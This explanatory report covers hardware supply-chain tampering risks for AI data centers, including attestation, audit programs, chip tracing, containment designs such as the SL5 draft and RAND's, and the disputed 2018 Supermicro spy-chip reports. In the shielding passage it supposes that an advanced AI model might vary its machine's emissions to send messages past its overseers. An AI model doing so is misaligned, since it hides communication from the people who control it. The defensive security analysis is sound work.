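The tests are good evidence that the software notices when a machine doesn't match its list, but weak evidence that it would stop a skilled attacker. Diamond and colleagues say their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which specialists try to defeat a system. None of the tests they describe involved an added chip or a part with a copied serial number. A memory module, for instance, typically has no key, only the rewritable chip that fraudsters already exploit. The NSA, which wrote the software for the Dell and HP laptops, describes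 it as a prototype unsuitable for production use.

Repairs also cause trouble because a machine no longer matches its certificate after a technician replaces a failed part. The owner can sign a supplement that records the change (a delta certificate), or a Dell technician can generate a new list for Dell to sign. A large AI cluster needs new parts all the time, so its owner would have to guard this approval process as carefully as the original certificates to keep an attacker from getting a tampered spare approved.

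Smaller companies sell platform certificates too. Puget Systems, a computer maker, says on its *Component Integrity Certificate* page that the service verifies that a system's hardware configuration is identical to when it left the factory, but the check covers only the parts listed in the certificate.

### Components with their own keys

A platform certificate is stronger if each important component can prove its identity. The main standard for this is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry group DMTF. The verifier queries a component, such as a network card, for the protocol versions and algorithms it supports and for its certificate. The verifier then sends a nonce, and the component returns signed measurements of its firmware and settings.

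Under the Open Compute Project's specification, the server must find every device that can attest, check its certificate and signed measurements, and then decide whether to admit, restrict, exclude or disable it. Each device must sign its own measurements, even a drive whose messages reach the server through a network card.

Designers who follow the specification assume that the factory is hostile and that attackers fully control its network. Each device therefore has a unique secret that nothing outside its key-generation circuit can read. The device uses this secret to produce an identity key, which the manufacturer certifies. The device then uses the identity key to certify a separate key for signing measurements. The manufacturer should count the certificates it issues as well as the devices it makes and scraps, because an extra certificate could give a fake device a genuine identity.

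NVIDIA documents how this works in the switch tray of its GB200 system, the generation before Vera Rubin. Separate roots of trust measure the firmware of the BMC, the main processor, the switch chips and a programmable chip called an FPGA. A TPM covers some startup settings and the programs that load the operating system. The BMC can collect the SPDM measurements for a verifier outside the machine. A compromised BMC could withhold them but not forge them, because it doesn't have the other components' keys. NVIDIA lists no measurements for the circuit board or its power circuits.

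Many of NVIDIA's network parts can also attest. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the BlueField-3 module, three generations of network cards, and the switch chip that connects GPUs in the newest racks. NVIDIA says one of the hashes on BlueField-3 covers the "hardware configuration" and the first firmware that can change. "Hardware configuration" presumably means settings stored in the chip, since a chip can't hash the physical parts around it.

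Some roots of trust are separate chips on the board, where an attacker with an interposer might get between the root of trust and the chip it protects. Caliptra is a free, open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into the chip itself. Microsoft announced it with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022, in *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*. Caliptra derives some of its signing keys from the chip's secret and the hash of the firmware it is about to run, so altered firmware gets a different key and can't sign with the old one. Anyone can look for flaws in Caliptra's published design, but a buyer can't easily confirm that a finished chip contains that design and nothing else.

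### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

A question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines the process for Hopper GPUs, which include the H200. The customer's software sends a nonce to the driver, the program the operating system uses to control the GPU. The driver passes the nonce to a small processor inside the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The software then fetches the GPU's certificate, traces it back to NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked it. After verifying the signature, the software compares the measurements of the driver and GPU firmware with reference values.

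NVIDIA publishes these values for GPUs, network cards and switches through a public service, according to *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a page from the IETF, an internet standards body. NVIDIA also runs a service that makes the comparison. Where a server combines Intel CPUs with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel describes its own service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers. But for the GPU, NVIDIA makes the hardware, certifies the key and publishes the expected values.

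A failed check doesn't necessarily mean tampering. NVIDIA warns that it permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some Hopper GPUs to keep them working, which changes their measurements and causes older drivers to reject them. The warning is evidence that the measurements reflect some facts about the hardware, but false alarms like this could get operators used to dismissing failures.

### Outside review of hardware and firmware

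Matching a reference value gives little assurance if the approved firmware is insecure. The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program, which began in 2023, uses approved laboratories to review the design and source code of data center devices and publish a short report. One aim was to review firmware as it changes, not only when the device is first made, according to Converge Digest's *OCP launches Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program*.

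S.A.F.E. doesn't specify which protections a device must have. In January 2026, the project published a companion set of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Hummel (2026), in *Requirements*, sets out the rules, and several of them bear directly on tampering:

- Manufacturers must remove connectors that a production machine doesn't need and protect the rest. The NSA's GODSURGE implant attached to a debugging connector.
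- A root of trust must measure all changeable code, as well as settings that affect security, and must report the results through SPDM version 1.5 or later.
- A complete server or switch must have a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra.
- The server must clear or write-protect the small identification chip on each memory module. Hummel prefers that the server do the locking at startup because suppliers have been unreliable about delivering locked modules.
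- PCIe links must be encrypted if the machine sits in someone else's data center or supports confidential computing, which protects data even from whoever runs the server. The stated reason is to stop an interposer from reading the traffic.

Under the last rule, an AI company that trains models in its own building without confidential computing could comply with S.O.L.I.D. and still send model weights over an unencrypted PCIe link.

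Existing hardware doesn't meet all of S.O.L.I.D.'s requirements. NVIDIA's March 2026 documentation for the GB200 switch tray specifies SPDM 1.1, but S.O.L.I.D. requires a newer version because it supports signatures that should withstand future quantum computers. The gap is unsurprising because the GB200 was already on sale when the requirements came out, but buyers will run such machines for years.

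A S.A.F.E. report doesn't guarantee that a product is secure, either. Under S.O.L.I.D., a product may have known vulnerabilities, and the buyer decides whether they are acceptable. The reviewers also have commercial ties to the companies they review. Tetrel, an approved reviewer, offers on its page *Open Compute Project* both to help manufacturers through the process and to conduct the independent review. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* predicts that the two programs will become the default for corporate purchasing, and ends by promoting the review service of Keysight, a testing company. The published reports are still useful, especially to smaller buyers who could never persuade a chipmaker to show them its source code.

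### What a valid attestation establishes

If a server passes every check, the buyer knows that a device with a certified key answered a fresh request and that the measurements match versions the manufacturer approved. With a platform certificate, the buyer also knows that the listed parts reported the expected identities. These checks should catch most swapped drives and cards, and many firmware changes like those in the NSA's leaked catalog.

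A TPM can confirm that a machine runs the firmware its user wants but can't show that the firmware is free of back doors, as *Securing the boot process* (2019), an article in the magazine *acmqueue*, points out. The user has to check for back doors, which the article considers impossible if the code is proprietary.

Attestation also does not examine most of the physical machine. NVIDIA (2025) defines it as verifying the integrity of a device's hardware and software, but the measurements it lists for the switch tray cover only firmware and settings. An implant with no key or serial number would not appear in those measurements, and a hardware trojan might not either. Some physical attacks let the attacker produce valid attestations. Many measurements are taken at startup, so they would not reveal a later change in memory, like the one Eclypsium and NVIDIA made to a model's weights.

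Finally, the buyer has to trust whoever issues the certificates. A manufacturer could certify a key that isn't in a genuine chip, voluntarily or because a government ordered it to, and the forged device would pass the check. Device evidence therefore works well against tampering by couriers, customs officers and resellers, but it is much less useful to a Chinese regulator who suspects NVIDIA or an American regulator who suspects Huawei.

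### Apple's inspections and other cloud operators

Apple addresses part of this problem by inspecting the hardware before it issues a certificate. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, the company inventories and takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing. It then seals the server with a switch inside to detect tampering. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple certifies the server's keys only after these checks, and users' devices won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

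An ordinary device certificate identifies a chip and its maker, but Apple's also records that people have examined the server around the chip. Apple does not name the observer or explain how the images are taken, so outsiders can't judge how small an implant the inspection would find. Users also have to trust Apple not to certify a key that doesn't belong to an inspected server.

In 2026 Apple began extending the service to Google's data centers, which use NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's own Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to which entries can be added but not deleted without detection. For any component that could leak users' data, attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to corrupt more than one vendor. This is less reassuring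 to someone worried about the US government, because the named vendors are all American.

Apple's approach is unusual. Converge Digest reported that Apple's four-level scheme for cloud AI security includes defenses against hardware supply-chain attacks only at the top level. Google and Microsoft have published more about their security chips than about physical inspection. Google said in a talk, described on the blog of chip design software maker Cadence, that it needed a root of trust in silicon because it was worried about national organizations and organized crime. In 2025, Microsoft presented a server design that uses Caliptra and puts the management controller and a root of trust on a separate module.

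Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) told a NIST workshop in *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone. Jeff Andersen of Google had contributed to the Open Compute Project's attestation specification, and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft had contributed to S.O.L.I.D. At the same workshop, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to use data from the production line to detect tampering during fabrication without destroying the chip.

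### Trusted foundries

The US Defense Department has tried to secure chip fabrication by approving the factory. In 2004 it started the Trusted Foundry program with IBM. The program gave the department access to advanced chips from a secure American plant, and later expanded to accredit companies that design, package and test chips. This approach protects against a dishonest employee or a foreign owner better than a signature on the finished chip, which only shows that the chip came from that factory.

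But the military buys too few chips to pay for a leading factory of its own. IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometer chips, the next generation at the time. TSMC makes NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs on a 3-nanometer process, so an AI company that insisted on GlobalFoundries would have to accept chips several generations behind. Around 2020, the Pentagon began moving toward what it calls quantifiable assurance, which relies more on evidence about the chips and less on the factory's status.

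### Tracing chips through the supply chain

A platform certificate's record normally starts at server assembly, so tracing where the chips came from requires a record that goes back further. Intel provides part of one through its Transparent Supply Chain program, which Diamond and colleagues used in their tests. Buyers can download a file listing components' part, batch, lot and serial numbers, with information about their sources.

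No common system yet links such records across companies. NIST's *Agenda, Presentations* lists talks on provenance by AMD, Qualcomm and Intel at an April 2025 workshop, where companies chose traceability as their top goal. In January 2026, NIST held a second workshop that also included cloud companies and carmakers. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* that participants thought the problem too large for any one company. But few wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, many were reluctant to share proprietary data, and they did not agree on who should pay.

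Packages that combine silicon from several suppliers make the task harder, because a buyer has to trace each piece. The cloud and chip companies set a modest first goal of agreeing within six months on the minimum data that a record must contain. They then want to test it in a trial that would also estimate the cost. NIST planned to start work on a prototype in 2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026), a report on a separate NIST workshop, suggests using purchasing requirements to give companies an incentive to take part.

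A complete record would be most useful after someone finds a bad part. Investigators could then trace its batch to other buyers, who would know which machines to open. The record would not show that a chip is clean, since a supplier can also document a tampered part carefully.

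## The view that a data center should be built to survive a tampered part

Some engineers assume that a capable state will eventually get a tampered part into a server despite vendor bans, inspection and attestation. They want to design the data center so that a tampered GPU, BMC or switch can do little harm.

The main attraction is that far fewer parts have to be free of tampering. A large cluster contains thousands of circuit boards, and nobody can take them all apart. If data can leave only through a few simple devices, the owner can examine those devices very thoroughly.

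### The attacker these plans assume

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research nonprofit RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. With help from 32 experts, RAND rated how feasible each attack is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security.

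RAND then defined five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Security Level 5 (SL5) should therefore withstand the most capable states, which are also the most likely to intercept a shipment of servers. RAND generally assigns a defense to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack that the defense is meant to stop.

Three of the 38 attacks use the supply chain, by way of services and equipment the company uses, outside code, or vendors that hold its information. The first category covers both tampered servers and compromised online services, so its score doesn't measure how likely a hardware implant is. The experts' views on supply-chain attacks varied widely, and across all attacks they agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to hardware tampering by states. RAND warns they may be too low, because many of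 the national security experts it consulted said most of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

RAND also considered only theft, not attempts to corrupt a model or take it offline. This gap affects much of the later planning.

### Limiting what can leave

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the top security level into draft requirements. They wrote them for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit, with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

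The draft requires an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the servers that handle protected models sit in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware caps how much data can leave it per second. The cap should prevent the theft of weights even if attackers defeat every other defense without being noticed.

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a number for the cap. If it were 100 kilobits per second, a thief using the whole link would need about 15 months to copy out a 500-gigabyte model. The same link could carry about 2,000 words of plain text per second, plenty for a research team but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users. In their draft, they suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

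The cap can work without anyone recognizing an implant or knowing which part contains it. It relies on the device that enforces it, so that device needs to be simple enough to inspect.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies this principle to data centers that only run finished models (inference). The design uses data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back whatever the software does. An inference site needs one such link to receive questions and another to send answers. To hide a return path in a diode, an attacker would have to add a light source at the receiving end, where there are few other parts to hide it among.

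RAND also recommends leaving out every feature the site doesn't need and using formal methods for the most important components. Formal methods prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. They can't show that the factory built that design, so someone still has to inspect the finished part.

Thiergart and colleagues require data exchanged between two SL5 buildings to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. If the first has been tampered with and fails to encrypt, the second still encrypts the data, and a tampered second device receives only data that the first has already encrypted. An attacker therefore has to corrupt both suppliers. But the draft defines "different suppliers" by who makes the device, and devices from two brands could contain the same chip. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether two or more such devices can secure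 a long-distance link against a state.

An implant with its own radio would bypass all of these links, as the NSA's FIREWALK could. The draft therefore requires metal shielding around the rooms and a second shield around each rack that handles protected models. The rack shields are required partly because an advanced AI model might itself vary the machine's emissions to send messages. They must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. This specification doesn't cover the higher frequencies that some newer radio links use. The draft also bans wireless devices and requires power conditioning to prevent anyone from reading signals from the power lines.

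The boundary fails if there is a path around it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, discusses the same problem for international agreements under which inspectors would use network taps to monitor a rival's data center. The taps work only if they intercept all or almost all of the communication.

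### Protection inside the boundary

The SL5 draft doesn't rely on the boundary alone. It has several requirements for the AI chips in a weight enclave, besides a root of trust and attestation:

- The chip must control access to its own memory, so that a compromised server can't read the model from it.
- It must encrypt everything it sends to other AI chips.
- It must refuse any firmware or other code that lacks a valid signature.
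- It must resist or detect physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted, and may have to erase its secrets in response.

Products on sale don't meet all of these requirements. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the first protection depends on a secure area in the server's CPU, so the GPU can't defend itself if that area is compromised. Chipmakers also generally exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. Vera Rubin's link encryption, which covers the whole rack according to VentureBeat, is progress on the second requirement. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to put such features into purchase contracts while the chips are still being designed, because nobody can add them later.

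For the supply chain, the draft calls for an inventory of suppliers, security terms that also bind subcontractors, and more than one source for critical parts where possible. It also calls for the buyer to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, and to test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work. Most of these entries are a sentence or two that refer to general NIST guidance, so they add little specific to a GPU server.

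Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass all other security mechanisms. This is true of the protections inside the chip but less true of the outbound cap, because a separate device enforces the cap, and even a GPU with a perfect back door can't send data through that device any faster.

NIST's draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, applies a looser version of the same idea to ordinary facilities. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) recommend "zero trust", which assumes breaches will happen and continuously verifies every user, device and program. An attacker who controls one component should then be unable to reach the model. They also recommend hardware roots of trust, though a trojan in one would undermine the checks that rely on it.

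The NIST draft calls the supply chain for AI hardware concentrated and poorly secured, and warns that nation-states target servers, AI chips and network equipment. But it leaves supply-chain defenses to a separate project and gives operators little guidance on how to contain tampered hardware.

### Theft, false results and shutdown

Containment is most convincing against the theft of weights, because weights are so large. But the boundary protects only the copies behind it, and RAND's 2024 list of attacks includes finding a less secure copy elsewhere. A site would also probably have to destroy failed drives that it could otherwise return under warranty.

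Small secrets are much harder to contain, since an encryption key would pass through even a 100-kilobit link almost instantly. The key could be valuable because, under the SL5 draft, transfers that exceed the cap go out on encrypted drives, and a thief with both the drive and its key would have the model. The model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is also far smaller than the weights, and RAND notes that an engineer can leave with it memorized.

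Limits on outbound data don't prevent false results, but an air gap does keep the attacker from sending new commands or checking on the sabotage. In an experiment, researchers from Eclypsium and NVIDIA changed a model's weights remotely, and isolating the site would block that route. An air gap would not stop a trojan with built-in instructions, and signed code doesn't protect against a chip that runs the right program but gets the wrong answer.

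The best defense is probably to repeat some of the work on unrelated hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes this for rival states that don't trust each other's machines. The data center stores a record of its work and gives inspectors signed hashes of it, so it can't change the record later. The inspectors then choose random pieces to recompute in a secure environment. Redundant computers check one another, and both sides have to trust only analog components simple enough to inspect.

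Random checks work well against frequent sabotage. If the site repeats a randomly chosen fraction *p* of its jobs and the trojan corrupts *k* of them, the chance of repeating at least one corrupted job is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a site repeats a random 1% of its jobs on a second computer, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 corrupted jobs, but only a 1% chance of catching a single corrupted job. A saboteur who waits to corrupt one important answer will usually go undetected unless the site repeats every important job. The second computer also needs chips of a different design, since two GPUs with the same trojan could make the same mistake. Different chips often round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow small discrepancies, and a careful attacker could try to keep the errors within that margin.

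Data centers already have some of these safeguards because ordinary chips also produce errors. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective processor returns a wrong result without warning. Google looks for it with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. These methods might expose a crude trojan by accident, but unlike a random defect, a trojan can be designed to stay inactive during a screening test.

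Operators are also prepared for machines that stop working, because this happens in ordinary use. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Training software saves its progress at intervals (checkpointing), and some systems repeat only the part of a calculation that a failed machine lost. If spare servers are available, a job can survive the loss of a few tampered ones.

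Spare capacity is much less useful if an attacker has altered a whole batch and every unit fails at once, as happened with the pagers that exploded in Lebanon. The spares may come from the same batch. An air gap and shielding can block a shutdown signal from outside, but they can't stop a timer inside the part. To protect against a timer, a company would need a second set of machines from an unrelated supplier, which few could justify for a whole cluster.

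### The price, and the problem of training

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, show how much a site may have to give up. To protect an AI data center from attack by a state, they chose custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few deliveries and minimal staff on site. The service can be intermittent, and users have to tolerate delays. They concluded that general-purpose equipment with added security controls "has limited upside", but their slides don't include the analysis behind this. Custom equipment also makes the buyer's shipments easier to recognize.

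The SL5 draft doesn't estimate what its shielded rooms, special chips and vetted staff would cost. The Task Force says companies needn't adopt everything now, but should start on the slowest items, such as buildings and chip features, so that they could reach SL5 within about six months of deciding to. This is sensible, but a company still has to pay for the building years before it knows whether it will need it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that companies' current best practices fall short of SL5 and that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

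Some of the money may have to come from governments. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and compartmentalized supply chains, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

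Researchers would also work more slowly. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid interactive programming inside a weight enclave and require all code to pass tests and be signed before it runs there. They try to limit the delay by allowing quick experiments elsewhere on the isolated network. That may suit researchers who only need a model's answers, but those who study its internal workings need the weights and would have to wait for approval.

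Large-scale training is the hardest case. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most widely used security standards were not written for it, and the newer plans only partly cover it. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. Microsoft, for example, links distant data centers with dedicated fiber, according to Guo and Tomlinson. For a model with one trillion weights, one full set of updates at 16 bits each is two terabytes, which would take about five years to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link.

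The SL5 draft would use encrypted drives for such transfers, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training across several sites infeasible. They suggest, speculatively, that some training could work with one exchange of drives a day, and they ask for other ideas. Training in a single building avoids the problem but requires enough power and space there for the whole cluster.

RAND's 2026 design covers only trained models, so a company could run a finished model in such a building while training the next one on a much less protected cluster, which a spy agency would presumably target instead. RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND argues that proven technology is good enough to start now, although its proposed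 next steps are detailed design and prototypes.

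## Whether the 2018 Supermicro implants existed

On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added spy chips to Supermicro server boards in the factories that made them, and that the boards had reached almost 30 American companies. This would be much broader than the confirmed cases of state tampering, in which the attacker altered equipment bound for a particular buyer. If the report is true, a state has already corrupted the production of ordinary servers from an American brand. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, but Bloomberg never withdrew it.

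### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

*The Big Hack*, by the reporters Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, begins with Elemental, a company that sold servers for compressing video. Amazon was considering buying Elemental in 2015 and hired outside testers to check its security. Supermicro had assembled the servers. On their motherboards (main circuit boards), the testers reportedly found an extra chip about the size of a rice grain, which the boards' design did not include, according to SiliconANGLE's *Homeland Security latest to deny Bloomberg report about Chinese spy technology* (2018).

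According to a summary by Meyer (2018) in *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, the attackers had disguised the chip as a signal conditioning coupler, an ordinary small component, and servers with the chip had reached Defense Department data centers and the CIA's drone operations.

In Bloomberg's account, the chip connected to the BMC and, while the server was starting, changed small pieces of the operating system on their way to the processor. As Fox News summarized it, the server would then accept changes to its software and connect to outside computers. The spies could send more complex code from those computers, so the chip would not need to hold much.

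The chips got onto the boards at Supermicro's subcontractors in China. Chinese agents either infiltrated these companies or coerced their managers, according to *DHS and GCHQ join the China spy BS brigade*, a Telecoms.com article. Bloomberg blamed a special unit of the Chinese army. American intelligence had warned the White House in 2014 that the army was planning this, Meyer notes, but the FBI did not warn the public, partly because it didn't know who the target was.

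Apple insiders told Bloomberg that the company found more of the chips on its Supermicro boards in 2015. Amazon allegedly found altered boards in a Beijing data center, and one person who had seen pictures said some of those chips were thin enough to fit between the layers of the board.

Bloomberg attributed its account to 17 unnamed people, including six current and former national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud business and three inside Apple. It published no photograph of a real implant and no documents. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), it said the 17 had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". This wording does not show how many of them knew about the chip, how many knew only about another part of the story, or whether any had held an altered board.

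### The altered connector at a telecom company

On October 9 Bloomberg published a second report, with a named witness. Yossi Appleboum, a former Israeli intelligence officer, ran the American business of Sepio Systems, which sells protection against tampered hardware. He said he had found an implant in a Supermicro server at a large US telecom company. The implant was built into the Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable, according to Calcalist's *Hardware Hacking Is a Global Problem, Says Cyber Executive*. Unusual communications from the server had led to a physical inspection. Converge Digest dates the discovery to August 2018.

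Appleboum gave Bloomberg documents and analysis, but a nondisclosure agreement kept him from naming the company. AT&T and Verizon told reporters they were not affected, and Sprint said it had no Supermicro equipment in its network.

The claim is technically modest, because the NSA's catalog had offered an implant in a network socket ten years earlier. But it doesn't corroborate the first report, because the implant was of a different kind and in a different place, and Appleboum did not believe that Supermicro was to blame. ServeTheHome's *Yossi Appleboum on How Bloomberg is Positioning His Research Against Supermicro* quotes him as saying, "I think they are innocent." He said he had seen similar tampering in equipment from several large American brands. He guessed that most of it happened after manufacture, since an alteration at the factory leaves "a name and address" for investigators to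 visit. He also described a case outside the United States in which someone bribed a courier to switch boxes.

If he was right, the telecom server is evidence of interception during shipping or a later swap, rather than tampering at the factory. Outsiders can't verify this, and Appleboum had a product to sell.

### What the companies denied

These denials were unusually specific, whereas companies often answer such reports with a vague sentence about taking security seriously. Specific denials are easier to disprove, so they are riskier to make if false.

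Apple (2018) said on the day of the report that it had never found malicious chips or "hardware manipulations" in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and knew of no investigation. Bloomberg had linked about 7,000 Supermicro servers to Topsy, a search company Apple had bought, but Apple put the number at about 2,000. Apple also said it was not under a gag order, which was the most popular explanation for why it might be lying. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, when it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab and concluded that the infection was accidental.

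Four days later, George Stathakopoulos, Apple's vice president for information security, wrote to the leaders of the commerce committees in both houses of Congress. He argued that the servers in Bloomberg's article would have made outbound connections, and that Apple's security tools constantly scan for such traffic and had found nothing. This is good evidence against an active implant of the kind Bloomberg described, but a dormant one would have produced no traffic. Stathakopoulos also wrote that some of Bloomberg's claims relied on a single anonymous source, and offered to brief the committees' staff.

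Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, responded in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. He wrote that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security review of Elemental, and that it found no modified chips or hardware. The review recommended other fixes, and Amazon made all the critical ones before the purchase closed. Bloomberg had admitted that it never saw this review.

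Bloomberg had also suggested that Amazon sold its Chinese data center equipment to a local partner, Sinnet, to get rid of the tainted servers. Schmidt called this absurd, because Sinnet had owned the data centers from the start and new Chinese rules for foreign cloud companies required Amazon to transfer the equipment.

Supermicro (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had told it of one. This could be true even if Bloomberg was right, since the alleged investigation was secret. But Bloomberg reported that Apple and Amazon found the chips themselves, which both companies denied, so either the report or their denials must be wrong.

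In an October 18 letter to customers, Supermicro also argued that a working implant was practically impossible because no contractor had the complete board design and inspectors compared the boards with their drawings at each stage. This argument is overstated. The counterfeiters behind the fake Cisco switches added a working circuit to another company's design, and a state could presumably steal the drawings or work them out from a finished board.

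### What governments said

Two governments commented within days. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on October 5 that "at this stage" it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple". The next day the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that "at this time" it had "no reason to doubt the statements from the companies named in the story". Neither agency said it had investigated, and the British statement does not mention Supermicro.

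At a Senate hearing on October 10, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen testified that her department did "not have any evidence that supports the article", according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’ regardless of Bloomberg story*. FBI Director Christopher Wray told the committee's chairman, "Be careful what you read." When the chairman pressed him on whether the report was accurate, Wray cited the FBI's practice of neither confirming nor denying an investigation.

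Rob Joyce, a senior cybersecurity official at the NSA, said at a business event that day that he had a good understanding of what the government was working on and did not see the alleged implants in that work, according to iPhone in Canada's *NSA Official Questions the Accuracy of ‘The Big Hack’ Report from Bloomberg*. "We're just befuddled," he said, adding that companies would suffer "a world of hurt" if regulators found that they had lied.

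Apple's former chief lawyer, Bruce Sewell, said he asked the FBI's general counsel, James Baker, about the allegations in 2017. Sewell said Baker assured him there was no substance to them, according to Gizmodo, which cites Reuters.

Wray said nothing, which an agency might do to conceal a counterintelligence operation. Joyce had less apparent reason to lie in public, since he could have declined to comment. Nielsen's testimony carries less weight because the FBI could have kept a sensitive case from her department.

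### The December 2018 audit

Supermicro hired outside investigators to examine its boards and announced on December 11, 2018, that they had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". Supermicro's letter does not name the firm, but *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) cites a source who identified it as Nardello & Co, a global investigations company.

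The investigators tested what Supermicro called a representative sample of boards, including boards in current production, the type shown in Bloomberg's article, and versions sold to Apple and Amazon. They also reviewed software and design files and checked for unexpected signals leaving the boards.

The result makes it unlikely that somebody changed the standard design, because the extra part would then be on every board of that type. It is much weaker evidence against an attack on selected boards. Supermicro did not publish the number of boards in the sample, and a random sample can easily miss a few altered boards. The boards that matter most were also unavailable because, by Bloomberg's account, they had gone to particular customers years earlier, and some would have ended up with the FBI. Customers could ask for more detail about the findings, but Supermicro released no full report.

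### Bloomberg's second investigation

Bloomberg published no further evidence for more than two years. According to Business Insider, which cites The Washington Post, Bloomberg reporters other than Robertson and Riley were looking into the story in late 2018. Robertson and Riley returned to it on February 12, 2021, in *The Long Hack*. They had now spoken to more than 50 people, some of whom agreed to be named.

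The article describes three kinds of attack through Supermicro products, only one of which involves an added part. The longest account of the article by a critic is *Supermicrofragilisticexpialidocious*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy.

| Alleged event | What was altered | What Bloomberg's sources said |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department servers, found in 2010 | Startup firmware | Thousands of servers sent data about military networks to China |
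| Intel, 2014 | A file on Supermicro's update website | Malware reached one server, then another a few months later |
| FBI warnings, from about 2014 | An extra chip on small batches of boards | Ten companies and a city utility received warnings |

The firmware claim implicates Supermicro more directly than anything in the 2018 article. Six former officials said that part of the malicious code was in a section that workers associated with Supermicro had customized. The same code appeared in servers from different factories, so investigators suspected that Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the engineering team. DCD, a data center trade publication, reported that the FBI began monitoring a few Supermicro employees in 2012. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro's management of knowing about any of this, and could not say how the investigation ended.

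Officials also allegedly moved to keep Supermicro servers off classified networks but kept quiet and left many others in place, so that they could learn what China was after without revealing that they had noticed.

Four of the named sources spoke about added chips:

- Mukul Kumar, then the security chief of the chip designer Altera, said he received a warning in an unclassified briefing in 2015. He called it "espionage on the board itself".
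- Mike Quinn, a former Cisco and Microsoft executive, said US Air Force officials briefed him, on a date that Bloomberg agreed not to reveal. He said the chip was "architected onto the final device", not soldered on later by somebody with a stolen board.
- Mike Janke, a venture capitalist, said the FBI briefed two security companies he advised in early 2018. They then examined tampered boards and confirmed the added chips, he said, but were not allowed to talk about it publicly.
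- Darren Mott, a retired FBI official, said a colleague described the chips to him in October 2018.

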